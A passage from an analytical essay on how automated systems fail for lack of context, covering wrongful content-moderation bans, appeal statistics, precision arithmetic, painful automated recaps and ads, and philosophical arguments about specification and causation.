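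The decisive fact in both cases was that medical staff had asked for the photographs, which the pictures didn't show. A more accurate image classifier might have recognised a rash or a swelling, but it couldn't have determined who had asked for the photograph.

Google's head of trust and safety operations, Jasper (2022), defended the company's system in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, saying that comparing uploads with confirmed abuse material kept the false positive rate "incredibly low". That is a good defence of matching, but Mark's photographs were new, so they couldn't have been in a database of known material. The writer John Gruber, quoted in *Google Account Deleted Due to CSAM False Positive* (Tsai, 2022), knew of no innocent person whom the fingerprint database had flagged. He thought errors by the other method were uncommon too, but said nobody can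 count them because people falsely suspected of child abuse seldom go public.

Google employees later looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, EFF reported, and the company refused to restore his account even after he sent documents showing that the police had cleared him. By then Google had the information its classifier had lacked, so the people and the appeal policy were at fault, and a better-informed classifier would have made no difference. Mark lost his emails, his contacts, the records of his son's first years and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number, according to Gizmodo.

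### Account bans at Meta

In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, many for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One was a former teacher in London, called Ryan in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Instagram banned him in May, and in June a human moderator apparently checked the case and upheld the ban. In late July Instagram restored the account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

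Meta didn't tell such users which post had led to the ban, so nobody outside the company can apply the repair test to Ryan's case. It acknowledged an error that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Some of the bans may have had nothing to do with context. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

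Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken control of the accounts, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but she recovered the accounts only after the New York Times intervened.

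If the hackers posted forbidden material, the software may have classified the post correctly but closed the wrong person's account. No post could show who controlled the account, although Meta's login records might have contained signs of a takeover. A rule that closes an account after one post leaves no time to check those records.

In July 2025, Meta expanded what could count as evidence for such bans. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, noted that users could lose their accounts just for liking or saving forbidden content. The earlier rules had mentioned only restrictions on certain features. Someone who saves a post to report it leaves the same record as someone who saves it to keep.

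Some systems look at behaviour rather than content. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and said that the company's automated protections had acted in error. If the first explanation was right, the system failed to account for the date. A burst of activity is suspicious on most days, but normal for a protest group on the day of its protest.

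| Case | Absent from the post | Present or on file, but unread | Ignored by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian videos | The purpose of an unexplained copy | Channel names, descriptions and earlier uploads | Probably little |
| Breast cancer post | Nothing important | The words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese | The awareness campaign, under Instagram's own guidelines |
| Google photographs | The medical request | Nothing known | The police finding, at the appeal |
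| Rodney's accounts | Who controlled the accounts | Perhaps signs of the takeover | Who had posted, if one post was enough |

### Why accurate classifiers make so many mistakes

When violations are rare, most of a classifier's removals can be wrong even if it seldom errs. In a hypothetical example, people publish a billion posts, and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, break a rule. If a classifier removes 95% of the violations and 0.1% of the other 999 million posts, it removes 950,000 posts correctly and 999,000 wrongly.

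The share of removals that are correct is called precision. If p is the share of posts that violate the rule, r the share of violations caught and f the share of innocent posts flagged, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

| Invented case | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, r = 95%, f = 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| Higher threshold: r = 80%, f = 0.01% | 800,000 | 99,900 | 89% |
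| More violations: p = 1%, r = 95%, f = 0.1% | 9,500,000 | 990,000 | 91% |

The higher threshold avoids nine-tenths of the wrong removals, but it leaves 200,000 violations up instead of 50,000. The classifier is as good in the last row as in the first, and its precision is much higher only because there are more violations to find.

Meta's actual figures are closest to the last row. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports, from the company's data, about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, when Instagram's precision was lower. Meta presented the same errors as less than 0.1% of everything people had published. Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentage understates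 the risk for somebody who posts about cancer or war every day, because the errors aren't spread randomly across users.

An average over all removals can also hide frequent mistakes in enforcing rules that depend on context. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook in a quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so it measures each kind separately before adding up its mistakes. In an invented example, if 95% of 300 million spam removals were correct but only half of 10 million removals for violence were, overall precision would still be 93.5%.

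Precision also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content according to the company's policies. A removal that follows the policy therefore counts as correct even if the policy ignores relevant context. Meta may have two people label a sample and a third settle disagreements, which helps catch careless errors, but all three can make the same mistake if none of them has seen the doctor's request.

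### What appeals reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. In the law's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from platforms' filings that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome for the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Automattic, which owns the smaller network Tumblr, reported that Tumblr users won 42% of their appeals.

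These are not error rates, because users are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. Perfect reviewers would reverse 53% of the appealed decisions, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

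A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret, because YouTube may make few mistakes or its reviewers may repeat them. YouTube may also receive many hopeless complaints, since it issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same six months. The totals also include online shops and don't separate errors about context from other errors.

Users whose complaints a platform rejects can go to an independent body, but very few do, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform. That figure probably overstates how often an independent body examined a post and disagreed with the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report, but it had ruled for the user by default whenever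 a platform failed to send the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms fail to send it in the "vast majority" of disputes about account suspensions, so the evidence is weakest for suspensions, the harshest penalty.

### The case for automatic removal

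Platforms have a strong case for automation, based on its scale, its speed and the harm it prevents. Fortune (2018) reported that in early 2017, only 8% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism had fewer than ten views when they were removed. After YouTube introduced machine learning, more than half did. Meta says its apps sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025, including more than 660,000 about inappropriate interactions with children. A report isn't proof of a crime, as Mark's case shows, but even if many were mistaken, the rest would describe a great deal of abuse.

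Moderating less also harms people. The account in the Oversight Board's 2026 decision had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review them promptly, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board upheld the account's ban. In the breast cancer case, it had also accepted that automatic removal may be necessary for child abuse and for intimate images posted without consent, where a delay does irreparable harm.

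How sure a platform should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving up a violation does harm H and acting against an innocent user does harm C, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds C / (C + H). If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongly removed post, the platform should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. If wrongly closing an account is 20 times as bad as wrongly removing a post, and closure prevents no more harm than removal, the platform should close an account only when the chance of a violation exceeds about 69%. The argument for acting quickly is therefore much stronger for hiding a suspicious picture than for permanently deleting fifteen years of someone's email.

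Meta has accepted part of the criticism. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in January 2025 that automated scanning for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes", as quoted in eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company focused its automation on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. That probably reduced the number of errors, but users who are still wrongly flagged are accused of the worst offenses. In 2026, the New York Times raised five bans with Meta, which said that all of them came from its older tools and that its newer tools make fewer mistakes than its staff.

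Appeals can repair some of the damage. For example, a reviewer who reads Portuguese can correct mistakes made by a classifier that can't process the language. When a post leaves out a relevant fact, the user needs a way to supply it, and the Oversight Board recommends letting people give written reasons. It adds that an appeal is useless if it runs the same inputs through the same automated process. Many of the more than 750 people who commented on that case said their appeals failed within moments or that they couldn't appeal at all. Appeals decided under the existing rules also can't help people whose circumstances those rules don't take into account.

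Correcting these mistakes also takes time. The breast cancer post came back in early December, after the October campaign had ended. Several people in the BBC's report recovered their accounts only after a journalist contacted Meta's press office. According to Wallace, Meta told Brazil's electoral court during the 2026 election that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, waited a week for Meta to answer her appeal. Meta then told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she couldn't request another review.

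## Unintended cruelty in automated memories and products

Software that picks old photographs to show people, or slogans to print on shirts, has far less power than software that closes accounts. Most of its mistakes are only irritating, but a few are unintentionally cruel. Meta can restore an account that it wrongly closed, but no company can undo the experience of seeing a painful photograph.

### Facebook's Year in Review

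On December 24, 2014, the web designer Eric Meyer opened Facebook and found an advertisement for its Year in Review feature. It showed a photograph of his daughter Rebecca among party graphics, with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Rebecca had died of brain cancer in June, aged six. Meyer had avoided making a Year in Review, but the advertisement kept reappearing with new festive backgrounds. He described the experience that day in a blog post, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (Meyer, 2014).

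According to Guzman (2015), Facebook had loaded each user's most popular photos from the past 12 months into a collection that the user could edit and share. Facebook measured popularity by engagement. Most people's most popular picture of the year shows a holiday, a party or a new baby, but friends also respond in large numbers to news of a death. In 2014 the Like button was the only one-click response that Facebook offered. Meyer pointed out that software can't easily determine whether a picture has many likes because it is hilarious or heartbreaking.

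Choosing by popularity also concentrates the mistakes on bereaved people. Suppose a father posts 200 photos in a year, and one of them, posted with the news of his child's death, gets 300 likes while the others get between 20 and 60. A program that picks the most popular photo would always choose that one, while a random pick would have a 1 in 200 chance of choosing it.

Meyer called the result "not a deliberate assault". He believed the designers had pictured a user with a good year to celebrate and had not thought enough about anyone else. His post drew more than 630,000 page views in eight days, and many readers blamed callous young programmers. In a second post, *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (Meyer, 2014), he objected to this and apologised to the Facebook team for the abuse they were getting. He also described how ThinkUp, a service that analysed people's social media accounts, had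 congratulated him on his most popular link, which was to Rebecca's obituary, with a cheerful line about how people loved what he had to say. Meyer knew ThinkUp's two founders and considered them among the most caring people he had met, so he doubted that a lack of empathy explained either mistake.

Some of his readers thought he was too easy on Facebook, and they had a point. Facebook had well over a billion users. If only one in a thousand had lost someone close that year and posted about it, that would still be more than a million people, and a company can plan for a group that large without knowing who is in it.

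By the repair test, the cause was mainly missing context. The program picked popular photos as intended, and its designers would surely have left Rebecca's picture out of a party advertisement if the program could have detected that she had died. The comments under the photos probably contained some evidence of her death. One of Meyer's readers suggested skipping any picture where words like "sorry" or "condolences" appeared in at least a tenth of the comments.

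A filter like that would have spared many people, but other readers' experiences suggest it wouldn't have suited everyone. One reader's Year in Review began and ended with pictures of a father who had died. It hurt, but the reader shared it anyway because that was what the year had been like. Another, whose mother had died in February, complained that the collection started in April or May and seemed to erase the loss. Even a program that reliably detected deaths would have no information about what each mourner wanted to see.

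To avoid the problem, Meyer proposed that Facebook leave the picture out until it was sure the user wanted to see photos from the year, and that it ask whether the user would like a preview. Anyone who declined could choose whether Facebook should ask again later or never.

The product manager, Jonathan Gheller, had already apologised to Meyer by email. He told the Washington Post that the feature had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer grief, and added "We can do better" (MPR News, *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app*). Meyer spoke with Facebook's design and content teams in the spring of 2015. In *A “Year in Review” Review* (Meyer, 2015), he praised that year's edition, which he found less lively and much more careful.

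### Pregnancies and weddings that ended

Advertising software can make a similar mistake when a correct inference goes out of date. In December 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, published an open letter to technology companies after her son was stillborn. While pregnant, she had used hashtags such as #babybump and clicked on a few advertisements for maternity clothes. The maternity advertisements continued after the stillbirth. When she marked them as "not relevant", advertisements for nursing bras and pushchairs replaced them. The credit agency Experian also emailed her, asking her to "finish registering" her baby so that it could track his credit.

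The software seems to have treated Brockell's clicks as a sign that her baby had arrived safely. A woman whose baby had arrived safely would also have no use for maternity clothes, and would click the same button. The two women needed opposite responses, but the form gave Brockell no way to show which situation she was in.

Brockell put the number of stillbirths in the United States at 24,000 a year, or roughly one in every 160 births. An advertiser who assumes that every late pregnancy ends with a healthy baby is therefore right more than 99% of the time, and a misdirected advertisement costs the advertiser almost nothing. The assumption is much less accurate early in pregnancy, since about one in four US pregnancies ends in loss, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (2021). A company that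 starts advertising to women as soon as they install a pregnancy app will often be wrong.

Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologised and told Brockell about a setting that hid advertisements on parenting. She had already looked for it while grieving and had not found it. The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018) explained that the setting covered only parenting, alcohol and pets. Facebook then showed her an advertisement about adoption, which she had never searched for. Brockell wanted the advertisements to stop as they had started, automatically and based on what she had shared.

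Lauren Goode, a writer at Wired, called off her wedding in 2019 and ended an eight-year relationship. *Technology is robbing us of the power to forget* (Thompson, 2021) reports that her feeds still treated her as a bride at the start of 2021. Engadget's *Recommended Reading* summary of her essay lists Facebook, Pinterest and the photo app Timehop among the services that kept showing her wedding material.

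Old photographs can be harder to screen than the one of Rebecca Meyer. Pixel Envy's *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* quotes Stephen Hackett, who dreaded seeing pictures from the time before doctors diagnosed his son's brain cancer. Such pictures may be cheerful, with no condolences underneath, and hurt only because of what happened afterwards. Hackett could tell his phone not to show a picture again, but only after seeing it, and it might stay on his mind for days.

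### The "Keep Calm" T-shirts

In 2013 shoppers found T-shirts on Amazon's UK site with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Knife Her" and "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot". The seller, a small company called Solid Gold Bomb, had used a script to produce variations on the British wartime slogan "Keep Calm and Carry On". Its founder, Michael Fowler, said that a list of 202,000 words had been cut to about 1,100, and that just over 700 of those were short enough to use. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* quotes him as putting the number of combinations of words, styles, colours and sizes "well into the millions". The company printed a shirt only after someone ordered it, so most of the designs existed only as listings.

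A seller might not check automatically generated slogans because there can be too many. Suppose a catalogue combines each of 700 verbs with five endings, such as "her", "him" or "a lot", and offers each slogan in ten colours, six sizes and five styles. That makes 3,500 slogans and 1,050,000 product variations.

| What a person checks | Number | Time at three seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 700 | 35 minutes |
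| Slogans | 3,500 | About 3 hours |
| Listings | 1,050,000 | 875 hours |

If one in every 10,000 listings ever sells, at a profit of £5, the whole catalogue earns £525. Paying someone £10 an hour to read every listing would cost £8,750. The business works only if a listing costs almost nothing to create, and having a person glance at it is expensive by comparison.

But most of those listings repeat the same slogans in different colours and sizes. Reading each slogan once would take an afternoon and cost about £30. ChannelX (2013) similarly argued that somebody should have looked down the list of 700 entries, and that the company couldn't simply call it a computer error. Someone reading only the verbs would have found "rape" within half an hour, but might not have caught everything, because "hit" and "knife" are ordinary words until "her" follows them. Popular Science found a shirt from another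 automated seller that read "I Love Motionless Girls", in which each word is harmless on its own.

Fowler accepted the blame and deleted the series. Amazon removed the company's listings anyway, and orders fell so far that the business effectively ended, according to Promo Marketing's *Industry Reactions to Offensive T-shirt That Shut Down Screen Printer*.

The script lacked general knowledge that any shopper could have supplied, the meaning of common English words, while Year in Review lacked situational knowledge, a fact about one family. An engineer who had never heard of the Meyers could have looked at Rebecca's photo and seen only a smiling child.

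### Recaps that can read

Language models have made the first kind of ignorance much easier to fix, since a model could check all 3,500 slogans in minutes, but they haven't ended offensive products. In the last days of 2024, Fable, an app for tracking and discussing books, gave its users AI-written summaries of their reading year. Tiana Trammell's summary praised her interest in Black stories and then added, "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?" *Fable App Generated Bigoted Reader Summaries* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that other users complained of summaries that were ableist or insulted their choice of books.

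Fable told Trammell that the summaries were supposed to "playfully roast" readers, in a reply reproduced by Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Fable’s Reader Summary Features Racism (And Probably AI)* (2025). The failure looks more like a wrong objective than missing context. The software already had her reading history, and dropping the instruction to tease her would probably have helped where more facts about her would not. Fable apologised, at first planned to keep the AI, and then removed the feature.

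Google has tried to supply the second kind of knowledge. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) warns that the model won't always know about a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes how the assistant might assume that a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course is interested in golf, when the parent goes there because of a son. Users can correct such mistakes, but Venkatachary admits that the model sometimes overlooks corrections.

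### What it costs to know

A T-shirt company can learn what "rape" means without invading anyone's privacy, but to find out about a death, a miscarriage or a broken engagement, a company has to read people's messages, buy data about them or guess from their behaviour.

Health Story Hub summarises a 2016 New York Times essay by a woman who deleted her pregnancy app after a miscarriage. Her data had already gone to other companies, and a box of baby formula arrived shortly before what would have been her due date. She had told almost no one about the pregnancy, but the companies could have corrected their records only if the app had also shared news of her miscarriage with these strangers. Google instructs Gemini to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, which protects users' privacy but presumably also makes the assistant less likely to detect that a pregnancy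 has ended.

A guess that someone is grieving does less damage if the company uses it only to withhold things, such as advertisements. Suppose a filter checks a million users, and for 10,000 of them, their most popular photo shows someone who has died. If the filter catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it spares 9,000 people and misses 1,000. Another 19,800 suffer the small loss of not seeing a party advertisement they might have liked. If the company instead used the same guesses to send condolences, 19,800 people would receive them for a death that hadn't happened, and 9,000 would learn that the company had been tracking their grief.

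Companies can avoid both surveillance and guesswork by asking users first. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes a 2025 recap that appears as an option on the home screen and doesn't open by itself. Users give up some privacy by letting ChatGPT draw on past conversations, but OpenAI doesn't have to work out who is in mourning before offering the recap. Google (2025) added an option to its 2025 photo recap to hide particular people or pictures and generate the recap again. Google doesn't have to guess either, but a user who discovers the option only after watching the recap has already seen the pictures they would have hidden.

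Fewer people will see a slideshow if they have to accept an invitation first, and some who ignore the invitation would have enjoyed it. The invitation can also hurt, though much less than the photograph. An opt-out protects people less well than an invitation because it leaves the work to people who may be in no state to do it. Meyer thought few users knew about the menu for hiding the advertisement he saw, and Brockell couldn't find the setting she needed when she first looked for it.

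Asking the user works for a recap because little is lost if they say no. Advertisers have more reason to avoid asking, since many women would refuse to tell a pushchair company whether they were pregnant. Brockell pointed out that she had never asked for pregnancy advertisements. A company that didn't infer pregnancies would not need to find out about stillbirths, but it would have to give up advertising to the 159 in 160 families who don't experience one.

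## Is missing context a separate source of failure?

Advertisers kept sending Gillian Brockell baby advertisements because they had no record of the stillbirth. Their code apparently worked, and they had nothing to gain from upsetting her. A sceptic could still call "missing context" a kinder name for a bad specification, or a label that anyone can attach to any failure afterwards. The argument for treating it as a source of its own has three steps:

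1. Some failures remain even when the code meets its specification and the objective ranks outcomes correctly.
2. These failures disappear when somebody supplies a missing fact in a form the system can use.
3. If changing one thing alone removes a failure, that thing is a source of the failure.

If all three steps are true, missing context is a separate source of failure, because it causes some failures that involve neither a bug nor a wrong objective. The sprinkler that soaked the guests at an unlisted wedding fits every step, but that case is invented, and each step faces a serious objection.

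### Would a complete specification have named the context?

A critic can object that the anti-theft device's specification was wrong because it didn't cover ferries, and that every other case of supposedly missing context also comes from a wrong specification.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, distinguishes requirements, domain properties and specifications. A requirement is something people want to be true in the world, such as only authorised staff entering a building. A domain property is something that is true whether or not anyone builds the machine, such as staff keeping their passwords secret. A specification describes what the machine does with its inputs, such as unlocking the door when someone types a valid password. The design works if the specification and the domain properties together guarantee the requirement.

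Suppose a care home installs the same door lock, and the residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them. The code, specification and purpose are unchanged, but the lock no longer keeps unauthorised people out, because a domain property that held in the office is false in the care home.

Easterbrook analyses Lufthansa 2904 in the same way, using a simplified rule for the thrust reversers. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification enables it if and only if sensors detect the wheels turning, which assumes that the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. That assumption failed at Warsaw, where the aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway. Software that passed every test against this specification would still have kept the reversers locked, although the requirement was sound.

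The critic is right that a better specification would sometimes have allowed for the missing condition, such as a wet runway. But a specification can mention only the parts of the environment that the machine shares, as Jackson explains in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. If a device's two inputs carry no information about ferries, an engineer can't usefully add "unless the car is on a ferry" to its specification without first adding an input. Even a specification that gave the best response to every combination of the existing inputs could have stranded the rental cars.

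If a specification must instead anticipate every circumstance to be "complete", nobody has ever written a complete one. Easterbrook imagines, for example, mice stowing away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and exercising on the wheels during the flight. He considers all specifications imperfect and thinks perfecting one may not be worthwhile. The critic can call every such gap a misspecification, but an engineer would still have to find out whether to change the goal or obtain more information.

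The objection exposes a gap in the argument. Suppose a simpler sprinkler stays off on any day when the calendar lists a party starting. If a party starts at ten in the evening and runs past midnight, the sprinkler soaks the guests the next day. The code follows the rule, the goal is fine, and the calendar lists the finishing time, but the designers reasoned badly from facts they had. So only some of the failures that remain after correcting the code and the objective come from a missing fact. That is enough for the conclusion, but bugs, wrong objectives and missing context don't cover every failure.

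The boundary is also unclear in learned systems. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that matters for safety. A model that learns only what it needs to predict reward may treat them as identical, even if the difference was in its input. Supplying that information again wouldn't help, because someone would have to change what the model learns to keep, which is arguably a change of objective.

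### Does every failure lack some fact?

After any failure, someone can name a fact that, if known, would have prevented it. A gambler who bet on red did not know that the ball would land on black. Knight Capital's staff did not know that the eighth server had old code. If all such facts count as missing context, then every failure involves missing context, and pointing to it does not explain why any of them happened.

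A fact counts as context only if it changes which action is right, so the definition excludes some missing facts. The fact that a customer's order was already complete was context for the router's decision, because it determined whether the order needed another hundred shares. The outdated server wasn't context, because the number of shares an order needs doesn't depend on which code a server is running.

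The gambler's case needs a different answer, which comes from work on unawareness in decision theory. Finding out which of several known possibilities has happened is different from discovering a possibility one had never considered. Grant and Quiggin use this difference to define sequential consistency. A person's choices are sequentially consistent if an old decision still looks best when she reconsiders it with her longer list of possibilities, ignoring any information that arrived after she made the decision.

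The gambler had always known that the ball could land on black, so the longer list changes nothing, and he was just unlucky. By contrast, the designers of the anti-theft device would probably have designed it differently if someone had told them that cars sometimes travel on ferries, even without saying which cars or when.

This way of judging decisions can also account for the cost of learning a fact. In the earlier invented example, detecting the rare state was worth 0.50 per decision. A designer who has never thought of that state would not pay for a detector. Once she is aware of it, she would still leave out a detector that costs 0.60, and any later loss would be a risk she accepted. If the detector costs 0.30, she would buy it, so leaving it out was a mistake that awareness would have corrected.

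At twice the scale, acting without a detector is no longer worthwhile and the detector is worth 1.98, so she would buy it even at 0.60. A fact can therefore be worth buying for a system with more authority but not for one with little. Missing context is a useful diagnosis when somebody could have supplied the fact for less than it was worth, and its worth depends partly on the system's authority.

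Some facts could not have been obtained with any reasonable effort. Binmore argues that more computing power can't eliminate surprises in a large world, and that nobody would fault Isaac Newton for not exploring whether speeds near that of light add up in the usual way.

Engineers can be in Newton's position too. On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, so that a crack would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. They had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the case to introduce "epistemic accidents", which result from beliefs that are well founded but false. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, he argues that errors can escape even rigorous assessments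 because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. If he is right about Aloha, it would be misleading to blame missing context, since nobody had the relevant fact to supply. But US investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, so some of the relevant facts may have been available.

Hindsight can also distort judgments about how hard it would have been to get the missing information. The sociologist Barry Turner found in the 1970s that unheeded warnings preceded the disasters he studied. Downer replies that when several trivial faults coincide to cause an accident, nobody can distinguish them beforehand from countless other irregularities. Knight's 97 emails may not have stood out at the time either. It is fairer to count only facts that somebody demonstrably had before the failure and had some reason to think mattered. The second angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX qualifies,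 because it was already on the aircraft and Boeing's engineers knew that sensors fail.

### Which causes are worth singling out?

The third step counts a great many things as sources of failure. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) imagine a student who gets an F on a test. She would have avoided the F if she had drunk less the night before, but also if a lion had eaten the teacher. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and the philosopher David Lewis dismissed picking out a few of them as "invidious discrimination". On their view, missing context may be only one of the many conditions that produce a failure, as oxygen is for a house fire.

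Philosophers call this habit causal selection, and Hitchcock and Knobe think its purpose is to direct attention to things worth changing. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. One day both wires touch it. People rated their agreement that each wire caused the short circuit on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. Moving either wire would have prevented the short circuit, but people select as the cause whatever departs from a norm, which can concern what usually happens or what ought to happen.

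This makes it harder to call missing context a cause. The sprinkler normally has no information about weddings, but a wedding is an unusual event. People who select whatever is unusual will therefore say that the wedding caused the accident, and treat the missing information as what the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose work Lipton discusses, called a "mere condition". But nobody wants to prevent accidents by banning weddings. The philosopher James Woodward similarly notes in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that lightning is rare but hard to control, so the rarest factor isn't always the best one to change.

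Woodward discusses a formula that predicts many of these judgments. If an effect requires two independent factors, C and A, the score for C is

1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C)

Knight's loss required both a faulty installation and a router with no access to the record of completed orders. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of installations are faulty and 90% of routers lack such access. The faulty installation scores 1 − 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.999, and the lack of access scores 1 − 0.9 + (0.01 × 0.9) = 0.109. This difference may be why people remember the loss as the result of a software bug.

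But the rare factor can be the wrong thing to repair. Woodward's example is a weakened immune system, which may not kill anyone by itself but can do so in combination with any of many infections. Missing information is often like this. Suppose 20 independent faults could each combine with a router's missing information to cause a disaster, and each fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The chance of disaster that year is 18.2%. Eliminating one fault lowers it to 17.4%, while supplying the information lowers it to zero. Missing context is worth singling out in such cases because supplying it prevents many failures that would otherwise look unrelated.

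Sometimes the absence of a fact also violates a norm about what ought to happen. In an example Woodward takes from other philosophers, a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. The Queen didn't water them either, but people say the gardener's failure killed them because watering was his job. Facebook's inability to read Burmese in 2017, when millions of people could, stands out because Facebook ranked and moderated Burmese posts.

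Causes can also overlap, so that a factor is a cause even though fixing it alone would not have prevented the harm. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a second assassin stands ready to do it if the first one doesn't. The first assassin killed the victim, even though the victim would have died without him. Similarly, a bug might soak the wedding guests at noon when they would have been soaked at one o'clock anyway because the wedding wasn't listed. The bug caused the noon soaking, although correcting the code alone would not have kept the guests dry. These cases don't refute the third step, which gives a sufficient condition for being a source, not a necessary one.

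### When the fault lies in authority or interaction

Another critic might blame whoever gave the system its authority. If the electricity company's program could only suggest disconnections to a clerk who phoned each household first, it would not have cut off the patient on the ventilator. Under the third step, the grant of authority is therefore also a source of the failure.

The harm did require both wide authority and narrow knowledge. But limiting authority, like the sprinkler's ten-minute cut-off, helps whatever the cause, so the fact that it helps doesn't show what went wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Lifeboats save the passengers, but the owner still has to learn why the ship sank before building another. The critic has a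 stronger case where nobody could reasonably have supplied the missing fact, because the system's authority may then be the only thing anyone could have changed.

Interactions among many systems are a harder problem for the argument. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when every component is working but the components interact unsafely. The Flash Crash was partly an accident of this kind. Suppose every trading program had received an alert at 2:44 that buyers were disappearing. Many would presumably have stopped buying or sold faster, and prices might have fallen further. Information that helps each program protect its owner can make the result worse for everyone, so supplying the missing fact would not have prevented this failure.

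Interaction therefore looks like another source of failure that needs its own fix. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart. Dulac and colleagues explain that this leaves time to correct a controller's mistake before it endangers anyone. The extra distance protects the aircraft even if nobody on board has more information.

### Verdicts on the cases

In the table, "yes" means this repair alone would probably have prevented the failure, and "disputed" means the evidence or the classification is open to serious argument.

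| Failure | Correct code | Better objective | Missing fact | Who or what had the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars disabled on ferries | No | No | Yes | The rental company |
| Waddell & Reed's costly sale | No | No | Disputed | The exchange |
| Knight's unwanted trades | Yes | No | Yes | Another part of Knight's system |
| Late braking at Warsaw | No | No | Disputed | Partly the aircraft's height reading |
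| Closed gas outlet at Moerdijk | No | No | Disputed | The plant's pressure readings |
| MCAS | No | No | Yes | The second sensor |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | Disputed | No | Yes | The car's earlier detection of her |
| Waymo's stalled taxis | No | Disputed | Disputed | Waymo's staff |
| Angry posts in X's American feeds | No | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Incitement on Facebook in Myanmar | No | No | No | Local organisations |
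| Removal of Syrian war videos | No | No | Yes | YouTube's channel records, or the uploader |
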